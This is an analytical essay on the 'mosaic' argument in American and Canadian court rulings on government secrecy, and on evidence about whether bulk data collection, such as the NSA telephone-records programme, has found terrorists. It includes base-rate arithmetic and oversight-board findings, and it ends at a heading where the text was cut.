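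A model can also combine facts wrongly. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the mechanism that lets models draw correct conclusions from new facts also leads them to false conclusions, because it associates concepts even when they have no causal link. Someone who asked a censored model for a missing procedure might therefore get a plausible but wrong answer, and would need expertise or an experiment to detect the error. To measure the danger directly, researchers have to remove a fact before the model first learns the subject, leave the scattered hints in place, and check whether the model's answers are correct as well as confident.

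## May a government withhold a harmless fact because of what it could add up to?

American courts have mostly answered yes, and they have seldom made the government explain how the harmless facts would combine into something dangerous. For decades judges have relied on a passage from a 1972 decision, *United States v. Marchetti*, quoting it in disputes over intercepted telegrams, CIA drug experiments and people detained after September 11. Canadian courts began with much the same idea but later demanded more evidence.

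### A CIA officer's article

Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969 after almost fourteen years, including nine months as executive assistant to its deputy director. In March 1972 the agency obtained a draft article he had written for Esquire magazine and an outline for a book. The CIA lawyer Warner writes in *The Marchetti Case* that the draft named agents, described relations with particular foreign governments and identified ongoing operations. Prosecuting Marchetti after publication would not have undone the damage, so the CIA asked a court to enforce the secrecy agreement he had signed when he joined. A judge signed a temporary order before Marchetti knew about the case, and made it permanent a month later.

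The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, upheld the order but limited it to classified information. It ruled that a judge could ask only whether an item was classified and whether the government had already made it public. The court left the executive branch to decide whether the item deserved to be classified. As part of its explanation, it reasoned in the mosaic passage that the significance of one item may depend on many others, and that judges know too little about foreign intelligence to see the connections.

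The passage therefore gave judges a reason to stay out of classification decisions. It wasn't a finding that any fact in Marchetti's draft would complete a larger picture. The draft was also a poor example of harmless pieces, since an agent's name is dangerous on its own.

Congress soon rejected this view of the judge's role in FOIA cases. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that properly classified records were exempt from FOIA without further review. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) explains that Congress responded in 1974 by telling judges to decide such claims afresh and letting them inspect the documents in private. But Congress also expected judges to give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn statement. Courts have generally followed the second instruction much more closely than the first.

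Marchetti and a co-author later submitted a 517-page manuscript, and the CIA demanded 339 deletions. The two writers produced newspaper clippings with similar information. Warner recalls replying that they could publish it if they attributed it to the newspapers, but they wanted it to carry Marchetti's authority. Warner's distinction is reasonable, because a rumour becomes more useful when an insider confirms it. But the CIA then dropped 171 of its demands, and the published book printed those passages in bold type, so readers could see what the agency had first wanted to hide.

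### Which messages did the NSA intercept?

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard a better mosaic argument in 1978. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War were suing over the warrantless interception of their international messages. Under a programme called MINARET, the NSA had searched foreign communications for names supplied by other agencies. Under another, SHAMROCK, telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of telegrams entering and leaving the country. When the plaintiffs sought to learn whether the NSA had acquired their messages, the government invoked the state secrets privilege.

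In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), Judge Robb explained how a yes or no could help a foreign government. Suppose that government had exchanged messages with five of the plaintiffs and knew which communications link each message had used. The NSA then admits to acquiring messages from three of the plaintiffs and denies acquiring any from the other two. One answer might reveal little, but if the three had used one link and the two had used another, the foreign government could guess from the pattern which link the NSA was monitoring and move its own messages elsewhere.

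This argument is specific about who would assemble the pieces, what they would already have and what they could learn. Robb then added more generally that foreign intelligence work now resembled "the construction of a mosaic" more than a cloak-and-dagger affair, and quoted *Marchetti*. The court read secret statements from the government and upheld the privilege for both programmes. The government had to show only a "reasonable danger" that an answer would expose secrets.

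The argument was weaker for SHAMROCK. A Senate committee had already reported that the programme gave the NSA nearly all telegrams to and from the United States until 1975. Confirming that the agency had one person's telegram would therefore reveal little about which links it monitored, though it might show whom it had found interesting. The trial judge had thought an answer would do no harm because so much was already public. Judge David Bazelon, who had also read the secret statements, agreed that the disclosures undermined the government's claim. When the full court declined to rehear the case, he accused his colleagues of a "willing suspension of disbelief." He also thought it perverse to give people who needed information to defend their constitutional rights a less searching review than anyone who filed a FOIA request.

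The plaintiffs made a mosaic argument too. About 1,200 Americans had been on the watch lists, and the NSA had distributed about 2,000 reports, so the plaintiffs argued that the court should presume interception if a plaintiff's name was on a list. Robb refused because the computers also selected messages that merely mentioned a listed person. His objection was fair, but the court treated two uncertain inferences very differently. It demanded a reasonable likelihood from the plaintiffs but accepted a reasonable danger from the government. It also let the government keep secret the information that could have strengthened the plaintiffs' inference.

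### The institutions behind MKULTRA

The Supreme Court adopted the mosaic argument in a case about the CIA's research on controlling human behaviour. From 1953 to 1966, the CIA's MKULTRA programme paid for work by 185 private researchers at at least 80 universities and other institutions. Some experimenters gave people LSD and other dangerous drugs without their knowledge, and at least two people died. In 1977 a lawyer, John Sims, and a doctor, Sidney Wolfe, filed a FOIA request for the contracts and the names of those who had done the research.

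The CIA released the contracts and the names of 59 institutions that had agreed to disclosure. It withheld the names of the other 21 institutions and all the researchers. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the researchers were "intelligence sources," whom a 1947 law required the CIA's director to protect. The Court held that the director could also withhold an institution's name, because someone who knew about a project there might use the name to identify the researchers.

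This is ordinary linkage, in which a contract describes a particular kind of drug study, the institution's name shows where it took place, and an old staff list shows who could have done it. Only one person might fit at a small laboratory, but dozens might at a large medical school. The agency could have estimated the risk separately for each of the 21 institutions. The Court instead accepted the director's overall judgment as reasonable, reasoning that he knew "the whole picture" and judges did not.

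The 1947 law also made the decision easier. Once the justices had decided that the researchers were protected sources, nobody had to show that identifying them would help a foreign power, or weigh the secrecy against the public's interest in experiments that had killed people. But later courts have cited *Sims* for the broader idea that officials can see connections that judges can't.

### Closed deportation hearings

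After September 11 the government closed all deportation hearings it considered of "special interest" to the terrorism investigation. Newspapers challenged the policy in Michigan and New Jersey. In both cases the government relied on a statement by Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counter-terrorism. He warned that open hearings could show what evidence had led to an arrest, how someone had entered the country and what investigators knew about a terrorist cell.

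In August 2002 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, ruled against the government in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*. It accepted that open hearings could endanger the investigation, but held that the First Amendment forbids closing every such hearing automatically. The government could still ask to close a particular hearing and explain why. The judges worried that the mosaic argument had no natural limit, since a criminal trial might also reveal facts that would help a terrorist.

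Two months later the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, reached the opposite result in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*. It acknowledged that Watson's fears were "to some degree speculative," words that Judge Sentelle (2003) later quoted with approval in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice*. But the Third Circuit was reluctant to test the credibility of security concerns, and it found no constitutional right to attend the hearings.

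Both courts accepted that harmless details might combine into something useful, but they disagreed about whether this possibility could justify closing every hearing. The government argued that even a request to close one hearing would show terrorists which detainee mattered. That is a real difficulty, like that of the database that reveals which flights are secret by withholding information about them. But closing every hearing also hides those that contain nothing sensitive, and it prevents the public from checking how the government decides whom to deport.

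### The names of the detainees

The D.C. Circuit faced a similar question under FOIA in 2003. The Center for National Security Studies and other groups had asked for the names of everyone detained in the investigation, their lawyers' names, and the dates and places of arrest and release. They cited press reports of mistreatment. The government had detained more than 700 people on immigration charges, 134 on federal criminal charges, and an undisclosed number as witnesses. It relied on an exemption for law enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to interfere" with an investigation.

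The trial judge ordered the government to release the names of the detainees and their lawyers. She held that this exemption required an individual assessment, and that a mosaic claim could succeed only under the separate exemption for classified information. The appeals court reversed her ruling, two to one.

Sentelle, who wrote for the majority, reasoned that terrorist groups would generally know where their members had been around September 11. They could compare that with a complete list of detainees to see which members the government had found and which it had missed. Dates and places of arrest would also show how the investigation had moved from place to place. The majority let the government withhold the lawyers' names too, because reporters could call the lawyers and rebuild the list. It rejected the objection that terrorists probably already knew about many of the arrests, reasoning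 that an official list would confirm what they suspected.

This reasoning is plausible for detainees who belonged to a terrorist group or knew something about one. Judge David Tatel agreed that some of the information was exempt, but said the government had treated all the detainees alike. One of its officials had conceded that some might have no useful information. Tatel asked what terrorists could learn from the names of people they had never heard of. Sentelle suggested that such people might have attended the same mosque as a hijacker. Tatel replied that if this was true of particular detainees, an official should say so under oath.

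A list of detainees could also mislead a terrorist. If the government detained two people in Detroit but questioned a thousand in Chicago, the list would point to the wrong city. The list left out everyone whom agents had questioned and released, although the majority had described it as a "comprehensive diagram" of the investigation.

Tatel also wanted the court to consider each kind of information separately. The government had given no reason for withholding release dates. Those dates mattered to the groups that had sued because anyone could combine them with arrest dates to work out how long each person had been held. The public could therefore have assembled a mosaic too, which might have shown whether the government was violating the detainees' rights.

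The concern was plausible. Earlier that month, the Justice Department's Inspector General had reported "significant problems" with the detentions, according to *Anonymous Detentions Ruled Legal* in The Nation, which was one of the plaintiffs. On 12 January 2004, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Detainee names stay secret to protect 'national security'* (2004).

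### Classification by compilation

In the detainee case, the government did not claim that the list was classified. If it had, it would have had to satisfy the rule for compilations in Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. The order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that the individual items do not already reveal. That relationship must itself meet the ordinary standards for classification, so an official must be able to describe the damage that disclosing it could cause.

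The list of failed communications circuits could pass this test, because it shows where a military network is vulnerable. The intelligence agency's phone book wouldn't pass merely because it was long. The agency would have to say what the complete book revealed and why that would be damaging. The army would also need a reason beyond the number of records for its guides that made six records secret but left five unclassified.

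Ronald Reagan's 1982 classification order had been broader, allowing officials to classify a single item if its disclosure would cause damage "either by itself or in the context of other information." NSDD-145 applied a similar idea to unclassified material two years later. Bill Clinton's 1995 order dropped the phrase about context and included the narrower rule on compilations. George W. Bush's 2003 amendments and Obama's order kept that rule in nearly the same words.

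The rule covers a collection the government holds. A FOIA dispute often concerns one document that somebody else might combine with information from elsewhere, and agencies have continued to make mosaic claims about such documents. The U.S. Department of Justice describes a ruling on CIA budget information in which the court deferred to the agency's view that, alongside figures already public, the release would reveal "too much trend information." Budgets from several years show when an agency's spending rose or fell, which a single year's budget can't show. In that case the court could at least identify the other figures and see how they would combine with the release.

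### Can anyone disprove a mosaic claim?

In a 2005 study, David Pozen accepted the mosaic premise but objected to how agencies had used it in court. According to his abstract, which Free Government Information reproduces, the theory attracted little attention for years until agencies began asserting it more aggressively after September 11. He called their use of it unfalsifiable, in tension with FOIA's text and purpose, and "susceptible to abuse and overbreadth."

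A mosaic claim is hard to disprove because it usually depends on information that nobody in the courtroom has. If a requester shows that a flight log reveals nothing when combined with everything published, the agency can reply that a foreign intelligence service may have something unpublished. If the requester points out that releasing similar logs caused no known harm, the agency can reply that the service may still be collecting related information.

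Mosaic claims conflict with FOIA, which puts the burden of proof on the agency. Courts are supposed to read the law's exemptions narrowly, and the agency must release any harmless part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the rest. But a mosaic claim applies to the harmless parts too. If an agency needs to show only that a fact might matter to someone, the requester has to prove that it couldn't matter to anyone, which is impossible.

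Officials can abuse the mosaic argument even when they are sincere. They may withhold too much out of caution, because they may be blamed for releasing a dangerous fact but are rarely blamed for withholding a harmless one. An official who fears embarrassment can also sign the same statement as one who fears a foreign spy, and a judge who doesn't ask for the missing steps in the argument can't tell which fear is behind it. Charles Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, said in a 2011 interview with Defense Media Network that he found the theory's growing use disturbing.

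Courts also count public information differently depending on who relies on it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a requester who argues that withheld information is already public must point to specific information that duplicates it, and press reports and leaks generally don't count. In one case, a court let the CIA withhold 180,000 pages about Guatemala despite extensive public information about the agency's part in the 1954 coup there. Yet an agency predicting what an adversary could assemble may assume the adversary will use press reports, leaks and anything else. Official confirmation adds something to a rumour, but how much depends on how widely people already believe it, and a court can't estimate that if it ignores unofficial information.

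### The case for deference

Judges do have good reason to be cautious about ordering a release. They can't know what an adversary already holds, and may not recognise a technical detail that would answer a foreign analyst's question. The agency doesn't know exactly either, but it may have reports from spies, intercepted messages and experience of how the adversary works. It also knows its own secrets, so it can see when a document comes close to revealing one. And a court can correct a mistaken refusal later, but it can't undo a mistaken release.

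These are reasons to trust an agency's answer to a specific question, but the agency still has to give one. Tatel made this distinction when the government's lawyers explained why it had published some detainees' names but not others. He was willing to defer to officials with relevant expertise, but not to lawyers' arguments, and suggested that the officials could give their reasons in a secret statement to the judge if necessary.

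Courts have sometimes given no weight to outside experts' opinions. The U.S. Department of Justice lists people whose views judges have rejected in favour of the agency's, including a retired admiral, a former CIA agent and a former ambassador who had written some of the disputed records. Such people may not know about recent threats, but if courts give little or no weight even to those who wrote or handled the records, a requester has hardly anyone left to call as a witness.

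A mistaken release can't be undone, but that isn't enough to justify withholding a document either, because it is true of every document an agency has. Delay also does harm. News in 2001 that someone had been in jail for months without charge might have helped to free that person, but the same news ten years later could not.

Pozen argued that judges should examine mosaic claims more closely, contrary to the precedents. They can do this without knowing everything an adversary knows. An agency can name a plausible adversary and explain what the disputed item would add to what that adversary probably has. The judge can then check whether the reasoning is coherent and whether it applies to the whole record or only to part of it. The government provided most of this explanation for MINARET in *Halkin*, but none of it when it argued for withholding every detainee's release date.

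### Canada asks for something more

Canada's Federal Court accepted the mosaic argument in *Henrie v. Canada* (1988). Henrie had been refused a security clearance and sought documents about the decision. Justice Addy considered what an "informed reader" might learn from them. Such a reader is in or close to a group under investigation, and knows its members and activities in more detail than the security service does. This reader could use a date or place that means nothing to a judge to work out which meeting an informant had attended. Addy upheld the government's objection to disclosure.

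*Henrie* explains the danger more precisely than *Marchetti* because it describes what the reader knows and how that knowledge would help. One new fact may be enough for someone who already has the rest of the information, so the argument can cover almost any fact in an investigator's file.

The Federal Court addressed that problem in two decisions in 2007. The first concerned Mohammad Momin Khawaja, an Ottawa man facing terrorism charges. Justice Mosley accepted that a mosaic effect could occur, but held that it would not usually by itself justify withholding an apparently harmless fact. The government also had to explain why that particular fact should stay secret.

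The second decision concerned Maher Arar, a Canadian whom the United States had sent to Syria, where he was tortured. A public commission had investigated what Canadian officials did in his case, and the government objected to publishing parts of the commission's report. Justice Noël held that the government needed evidence of a mosaic effect and could not merely allege one. He allowed some of the disputed passages to be published and kept others secret.

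Canadian judges apply a different law, so these rulings don't show that they are better than American judges at predicting what an adversary can infer. Under the Canada Evidence Act, a judge who finds that disclosure would harm national security must still decide whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy. In the United States, the state secrets privilege is absolute once a court upholds it, and the FOIA exemption for properly classified information doesn't require a judge to weigh the public interest. A Canadian judge can therefore accept that a fact might help an adversary slightly and still order its release because the public has a strong need for it.

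## Does combining everyone's records find unknown terrorists?

Popp and Poindexter distinguish subject-based searches, which follow links from a known suspect, from pattern-based searches, which look for unknown plotters. Both can use the same records on the whole population, so people often defend collecting those records by citing successes that began with a known suspect. Over the last 25 years, following links has worked much better than searching by pattern, and even following links has seldom required everyone's records.

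### Two names in the San Diego phone book

Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, used the official inquiry into the September 11 attacks to argue for following links. (Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation.) In January 2000, surveillance of a terrorist planning meeting in Kuala Lumpur identified two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. In March the CIA learned that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it didn't tell the FBI or the State Department. Al-Mihdhar had been on the same flight and later left the country. In January 2001, investigators of the bombing of the warship USS Cole identified him again, but he returned to the United States on a new visa that July.

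On 21 August 2001, an FBI analyst working at the CIA finally understood what the two men's visits meant. The FBI assigned one agent to find al-Mihdhar. The agent had never handled a counter-terrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case. Al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego phone book. The 9/11 Commission concluded that finding and detaining the two men could have derailed the plot.

The missing information was a few names that one agency held and another needed, not the travel and shopping records of 300 million people. Jonas and Harper admitted that this is easier to see in hindsight, and they didn't suggest that a proper investigation would have caught all nineteen hijackers.

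They did not object to mosaics as such. In one of their examples, an informant in Europe reports that a man visited Afghanistan in June 2001, business records in Texas show that he later learned to scuba dive, and a computer captured in Pakistan reveals that al-Qaeda wants divers to mine cruise ships. Together these facts may justify investigating him. Analysts can recognise the combination because they start with a named person and a known plan, so they know which of his many activities matter.

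### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose that 3,000 people in a country of 300 million are plotting attacks. A computer test of everyone's records catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everybody else. It therefore flags

3,000 × 0.99 = 2,970 plotters, and

299,997,000 × 0.001 ≈ 300,000 innocent people.

Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged are plotters, even though the test is 990 times more likely to flag a plotter than an innocent person. The base rate, meaning the share of the population who are plotters, is so low that a flag only raises the odds that someone is a plotter from 1:99,999 to about 1:101.

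The example also favors the test by assuming a large number of plotters. If there were only nineteen, the test would probably flag all of them, along with the same 300,000 innocent people. If an investigator needed one working day to clear each innocent person, clearing them all would take 1,200 investigators a year of 250 working days.

Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, gave the US Senate almost the same calculation but said that critics stopped too early. Taipale (2007) argued in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* that a real system would test people in stages. A second test with the same error rates, applied only to people flagged by the first, would leave about 2,940 plotters and 300 innocent people. More than nine out of ten suspects would then be plotters, and the agency would have missed only 60 plotters.

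This reply refutes the claim that a low base rate makes the search impossible whatever the method. But the second test removes so many false alarms only if its errors are independent of the first test's, meaning that innocent people who fail the first test are no more likely than other innocent people to fail the second.

Several tests often flag an innocent person for the same reason. A man with elderly parents in Yemen may phone the country late at night, send money there and fly out at short notice. Tests based on calls, payments and flights would each flag him, all because his parents live there. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), by a committee that advised the government on data mining, describes another shared cause. When software mistakenly merges two people's records, a cluster of information about one of them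 is wrong, and any test that uses the merged file may give a wrong result.

Suppose one in ten of the 300,000 false alarms comes from a cause like this, which affects every test, and the rest happen by chance. Each test on its own is as accurate as before.

| Stage | Plotters left | Innocent people left | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 3,000 | 299,997,000 | 0.001% |
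| One test | 2,970 | 300,000 | 1% |
| Two independent tests | 2,940 | 300 | 91% |
| Two tests with a shared weakness | 2,940 | 30,270 | 9% |
| Three tests with a shared weakness | 2,911 | 30,000 | 9% |

The second test clears nearly all the people flagged by chance, but none of the 30,000 whose flags have a shared cause. A third test of the same kind clears almost no more innocent people and misses 29 more plotters.

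An agency could check for this problem without knowing who the plotters are. If the errors are independent, about 3,240 people should fail both tests. If 33,000 fail both, either the country has far more plotters than anybody thought or the tests tend to wrongly flag the same people. Investigating a sample of those 33,000 would show which. The 99% figure is much harder to check because the agency would need to run the tests on known plotters.

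The errors are most likely to be independent when the second stage uses a different kind of evidence. Taipale's example begins with all frequent-flyer accounts. Software finds the accounts that several people share, then checks those for links to suspected terrorists, such as a phone number a suspect has used. Most people who share an account are probably relatives or colleagues, and they are unlikely to have a suspect's phone number. The second stage works because somebody already has that number, so the search has become partly subject-based. Taipale thought of the two kinds of search as ends of a spectrum, and his example falls between them. It doesn't show that a search without such a lead would work.

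### Learning from very few attacks

The calculation so far has assumed that someone can build a test that catches 99% of plotters. Jonas and Harper mainly argued that nobody can, because there are too few attacks to learn from. Credit card companies can learn what fraud looks like from thousands of known cases a year, and retailers have millions of purchases to learn from. Major terrorist attacks happened only once or twice every few years, and each was planned and carried out differently.

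Without a known pattern, analysts might look for anything unusual. Jonas and Harper argued that nearly everyone is unusual in some way, and that terrorists could escape notice by behaving as normally as possible. Investigating an innocent person also does far more harm than sending an advertisement to someone who isn't interested. More than 90% of people ignore even a well-aimed advertisement, but each failure wastes only about a dollar and a moment of the person's time.

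Taipale answered that attacks are rare but the preparations for them are not. Software could learn to recognise identity theft, front businesses, money transfers and weapons purchases separately, and analysts could then look for people who turn up in several of these searches. Red teams could fill some of the gaps by imagining plots, using training manuals that militants publish online. He also thought evasion could give people away. When British forces fighting the IRA set up a roadblock, they often watched the side roads for drivers who turned off to avoid it.

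This argument is partly convincing. A detector for identity theft can be tested on real identity thieves, which solves part of the problem of learning from few examples. But nearly all the people it finds will be ordinary thieves, so terrorists will remain rare among them until analysts combine several detectors. Even then, a professional criminal may set off many of the detectors. The roadblock worked because soldiers could see the driver turn, but a person who pays in cash to avoid leaving a record looks much like one who prefers cash.

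Both sides could find support in an experiment by Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint. In the days after September 11, he searched his records for people in America who he thought might have ties to terrorism, using criteria that included ethnicity and religion. He eventually listed the 1,200 people he considered most dangerous, and five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper counted this as a failure because more than 99% of the people on the list had nothing to do with the attacks.

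That understates the result, because nineteen hijackers in a country of 300 million is about one person in 16 million, while one in 240 people on Asher's list was a hijacker, and the FBI could have investigated all 1,200 people on it. Data analysts call this kind of improvement "lift", and Taipale argued that any appreciable lift helps an agency decide where to send its investigators. Jonas and Harper's stronger objection is that Asher drew up the list after the attacks, when everyone knew what kind of people had carried them out, so it doesn't show what he would have found beforehand. A list built on religion would also have put many Muslims under suspicion only because of their faith.

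The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Taipale quoted a March 2006 blog post in which Jonas wrote that data mining could be "quite useful" for deciding which of the hundreds of thousands of people with expired visas to look at first. Ranking a limited group that officials already have reason to check is far easier than finding a plotter among everybody.

### The National Research Council's answer

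The National Research Council committee took a position between them in 2008. It concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". A search for anomalies would turn up more harmless ones than any reasonable number of investigators could check.

But the committee saw some value in searching for patterns that analysts had a reason to look for, either because earlier terrorists had followed them or because a particular target could be attacked in only a few ways. Even a search that caught only imitators of past plots would force other terrorists to try unproven methods. Analysts should treat a match as a reason to look further, and nobody should be arrested, searched or denied a right because of a match alone.

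The committee was cautious mostly because of the data. A bank that suspects fraud can phone the customer, find out within minutes whether it was right, and use the answer to improve its software. Counter-terrorism agencies rarely find out whether their suspicions were right. They also have to join records from databases that identify people in different ways, and the committee warned that the resulting "mosaic" would probably contain many errors even if each database was good. It found that nobody seemed to measure the accuracy of such matching systematically. Some programs can spot a bad match when the same information appears in more than one source, but the committee thought this overlap was too uncommon to correct most mistakes.

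The committee proposed a minimum test, in which researchers hide records like those of the September 11 hijackers in a large dataset and see whether the software finds them. There is no justification for giving people's records to software that fails this test, and passing it shows only that the software can find a plot like one that has already happened. The committee also rejected the argument that a new programme must be better than doing nothing, since false leads take investigators away from real ones.

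### How every phone call became "relevant"

The largest known American experiment in collecting everyone's records was the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which was not a pattern search. David Medine, chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, described it to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). The NSA began the collection soon after September 11 on the president's authority, and in May 2006 it obtained approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years.

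Analysts could search the records for a number's contacts only after one of 22 officials found a reasonable suspicion that the number was associated with terrorism. They could then retrieve every number in contact with that one, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. If each person were in touch with 100 others and no contacts overlapped, three steps would reach 100 × 100 × 100, or a million people. From 2012 the NSA's computers ran these searches automatically for all approved numbers and put the results in a separate database, which analysts could search without showing further suspicion.

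The legal basis was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an authorised investigation. A call between two strangers in Ohio isn't relevant to a terrorism investigation in any ordinary sense. The mosaic argument for keeping everything was that the complete collection is relevant even though almost none of the individual records are, because an analyst can trace a call from a suspect to an unknown accomplice only if the records are there to search.

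The board thought this made the word "relevant" circular and "unlimited in scope". The records counted as relevant only because the government had chosen a search method that needed all of them. The same reasoning would cover bank payments, car journeys or anything else that might one day connect two people. In a passage that Techdirt (2014) reproduces, the board also pointed out that the law requires the records to be relevant to "an" investigation, which suggests a specific one that already exists.

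A large collection of records can be valuable even when the average record adds almost nothing. Whether that value justifies collecting everyone's records depends on how often a useful one turns up, and on whether investigators could have obtained it by asking for one suspect's records.

### What the telephone records found

After newspapers began publishing stories based on Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013, President Obama defended the NSA's programmes by saying they had averted at least 50 threats. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, cited more than 50 potential terrorist events in over 20 countries. But that figure covered several programmes. At a Senate hearing in October, Alexander accepted that there were only one or two cases in which terrorist activity would have continued without the telephone records.

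In *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a report for the Washington research organisation New America, Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014) checked the claim against public records. They looked for what had started the investigations of 225 people whom the United States had charged with terrorism since September 11, or who had died before being charged. Ordinary methods, such as informants and tips from relatives, had started 60% of the investigations. The telephone records had played an identifiable part in at most four cases, or 1.8%.

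Those four people were all defendants in one case. Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego, and three others had sent about $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a Somali group allied with al-Qaeda. They weren't planning an attack. The FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before tapping Moalin's phone, although officials said the database saved precious time.

The 1.8% figure is uncertain because the researchers could not tell what had started the investigation for 62 of the 225 people. The true share could in principle be as high as 29%. They thought the government was unlikely to hide major successes just when it needed to justify the programme, which is a reasonable inference but not a measurement.

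Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, made four other objections:

- The NSA is a foreign intelligence agency, so its successes will mostly concern foreigners overseas, whom the count left out.
- Disrupting a plot abroad may never lead to an American prosecution.
- Information can matter long after an investigation begins. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, for instance, the FBI needed to know whether the bombers had contacts overseas.
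- Of the 105 incidents behind the 225 cases, 24 happened before the 2006 legal authority existed.

Wittes didn't consider the last point devastating, because the NSA had been collecting phone records before 2006 under another authority. His first two objections are serious for the NSA's foreign programmes but weaker for the telephone records, which the NSA collected mainly to find suspects inside the United States. His point about Boston is the strongest of the four.

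The oversight board's review avoids most of these problems. Its members had classified briefings and asked whether the records had made a concrete difference at any stage, not only at the start. They found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. It had also provided extra leads on known suspects, but these largely duplicated the FBI's own work. In some foreign plots, it had helped show that there was no American connection. The board called this "minimal value" and recommended ending the programme.

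Two of the five members disagreed with that recommendation. Rappler reported that one of them, Elisebeth Collins Cook, wanted to modify the programme and rejected the majority's analysis of how well it worked. A defender could also say that seven years is too short a trial for a tool meant to stop a catastrophe. If a plot on the scale of September 11 occurred once in twenty years on average, seven years would pass without one about 70% of the time. That could explain the lack of a spectacular success, but a tool that can find the members of a large plot should also find some members of small ones, and the board had looked for those.

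Federal judges disagreed about how much proof to demand. In *Klayman*, Richard Leon doubted the programme's value because he had seen no evidence that searching the database had ever prevented an attack by being faster than other methods. Eleven days later William Pauley, a judge in New York, upheld the programme and accepted that giving examples of its successes could reveal intelligence methods. Secrecy may explain why the public heard of so few successes, but the board also found few in classified files.

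In July 2014 the board judged another surveillance programme, Section 702, to be a strong and effective tool against terrorism, according to E Pluribus Unum's *PCLOB issues report on U.S. government surveillance under Section 702 of FISA*. Under Section 702, the NSA obtains the communications of chosen foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. Geoffrey Stone, a law professor who served on a separate White House review, called the difference between the two programmes "night and day" in an interview that Bergen and colleagues quote. Section 702 collects a great deal, including Americans' messages to the people it targets, but each search begins with a target. It also collects what people say, which may account for much of the difference.

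### The end of the telephone programme

In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected the government's reading of "relevant", and Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk programme. From 30 November the records stayed with the telephone companies. PCLOB explains that the government then had to name a specific search term, such as a phone number, that it reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism, and could follow calls from that term for two steps instead of three.

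Even that brought the NSA 434 million records in 2018, including duplicates, covering more than 19 million phone numbers, according to PCLOB. POGO's *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance* notes that there were only 11 new targets that year, though some collection may have carried over from the 40 targets of 2017. If all 40 are counted, each one led to an average of more than 480,000 numbers. Automated marketing calls probably inflated the figure, since a company that calls a suspect also calls many other people. For the same reason, a chain of calls can be poor evidence of a relationship.

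Between 2015 and 2019, the NSA wrote 15 intelligence reports using records from the new system, according to Setzer (2020) in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*. Only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have. After one, the FBI looked into a person and took no further action. The other concerned a phone number the authorities already knew and led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

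The NSA suspended the system in early 2019. According to PCLOB, the agency cited the programme's "relative intelligence value", its costs, and problems with legal compliance and data accuracy. The NSA knew the programme's secret results, so its decision that the programme wasn't worth continuing in that form is better evidence than any outsider's count. However, that decision concerned the narrower successor, not the original collection.

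### The dispute in 2026

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Cindy Cohn, a civil liberties lawyer, argue in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (2026) that the telephone programme was typical. They write that the national security agencies have never published a full account of what mass surveillance costs and achieves, or shown that it stopped attacks they could not have prevented otherwise. In their view, the examples officials offer under public pressure regularly fail to withstand scrutiny.

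Schneier and Cohn's claim is well supported for the telephone records. The board's finding on Section 702 counts against their broader claim, at least for readers who regard that programme as mass surveillance. Their definition includes tapping the internet's main cables, so the disagreement is partly about whether scanning many messages for a few chosen targets belongs in the same category as keeping everybody's records. The lack of an evaluation is a reason to demand one, but it doesn't prove that a programme failed.

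The official position has moved towards buying records. Schneier and Cohn report that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed to Congress that the bureau buys information about Americans from data brokers and intends to continue. They also describe how police and immigration officers now use mass surveillance for purposes that have little to do with terrorism. A search for a stolen car's number plate is far more likely to succeed than a search for an unknown plotter, because car thieves are much more common than terrorists and police usually start with a crime that has already happened.

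Flock, a company that runs networks of number-plate cameras, treats matches that police get from its database as if they were solved crimes, according to Schneier and Cohn. A match shows only that a camera saw the car. To learn whether police needed the camera to solve the crime, someone has to go through the cases, as the oversight board did with the telephone records, and ask what police would have found without it.

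## Do more pieces give analysts and judges a truer picture?

Richards Heuer of the CIA thought that analysts' failures usually had causes other than missing information, which people who defend collecting everything often blame. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986, which drew on psychologists' experiments with people who had to make judgments from incomplete information.

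### The picture comes first

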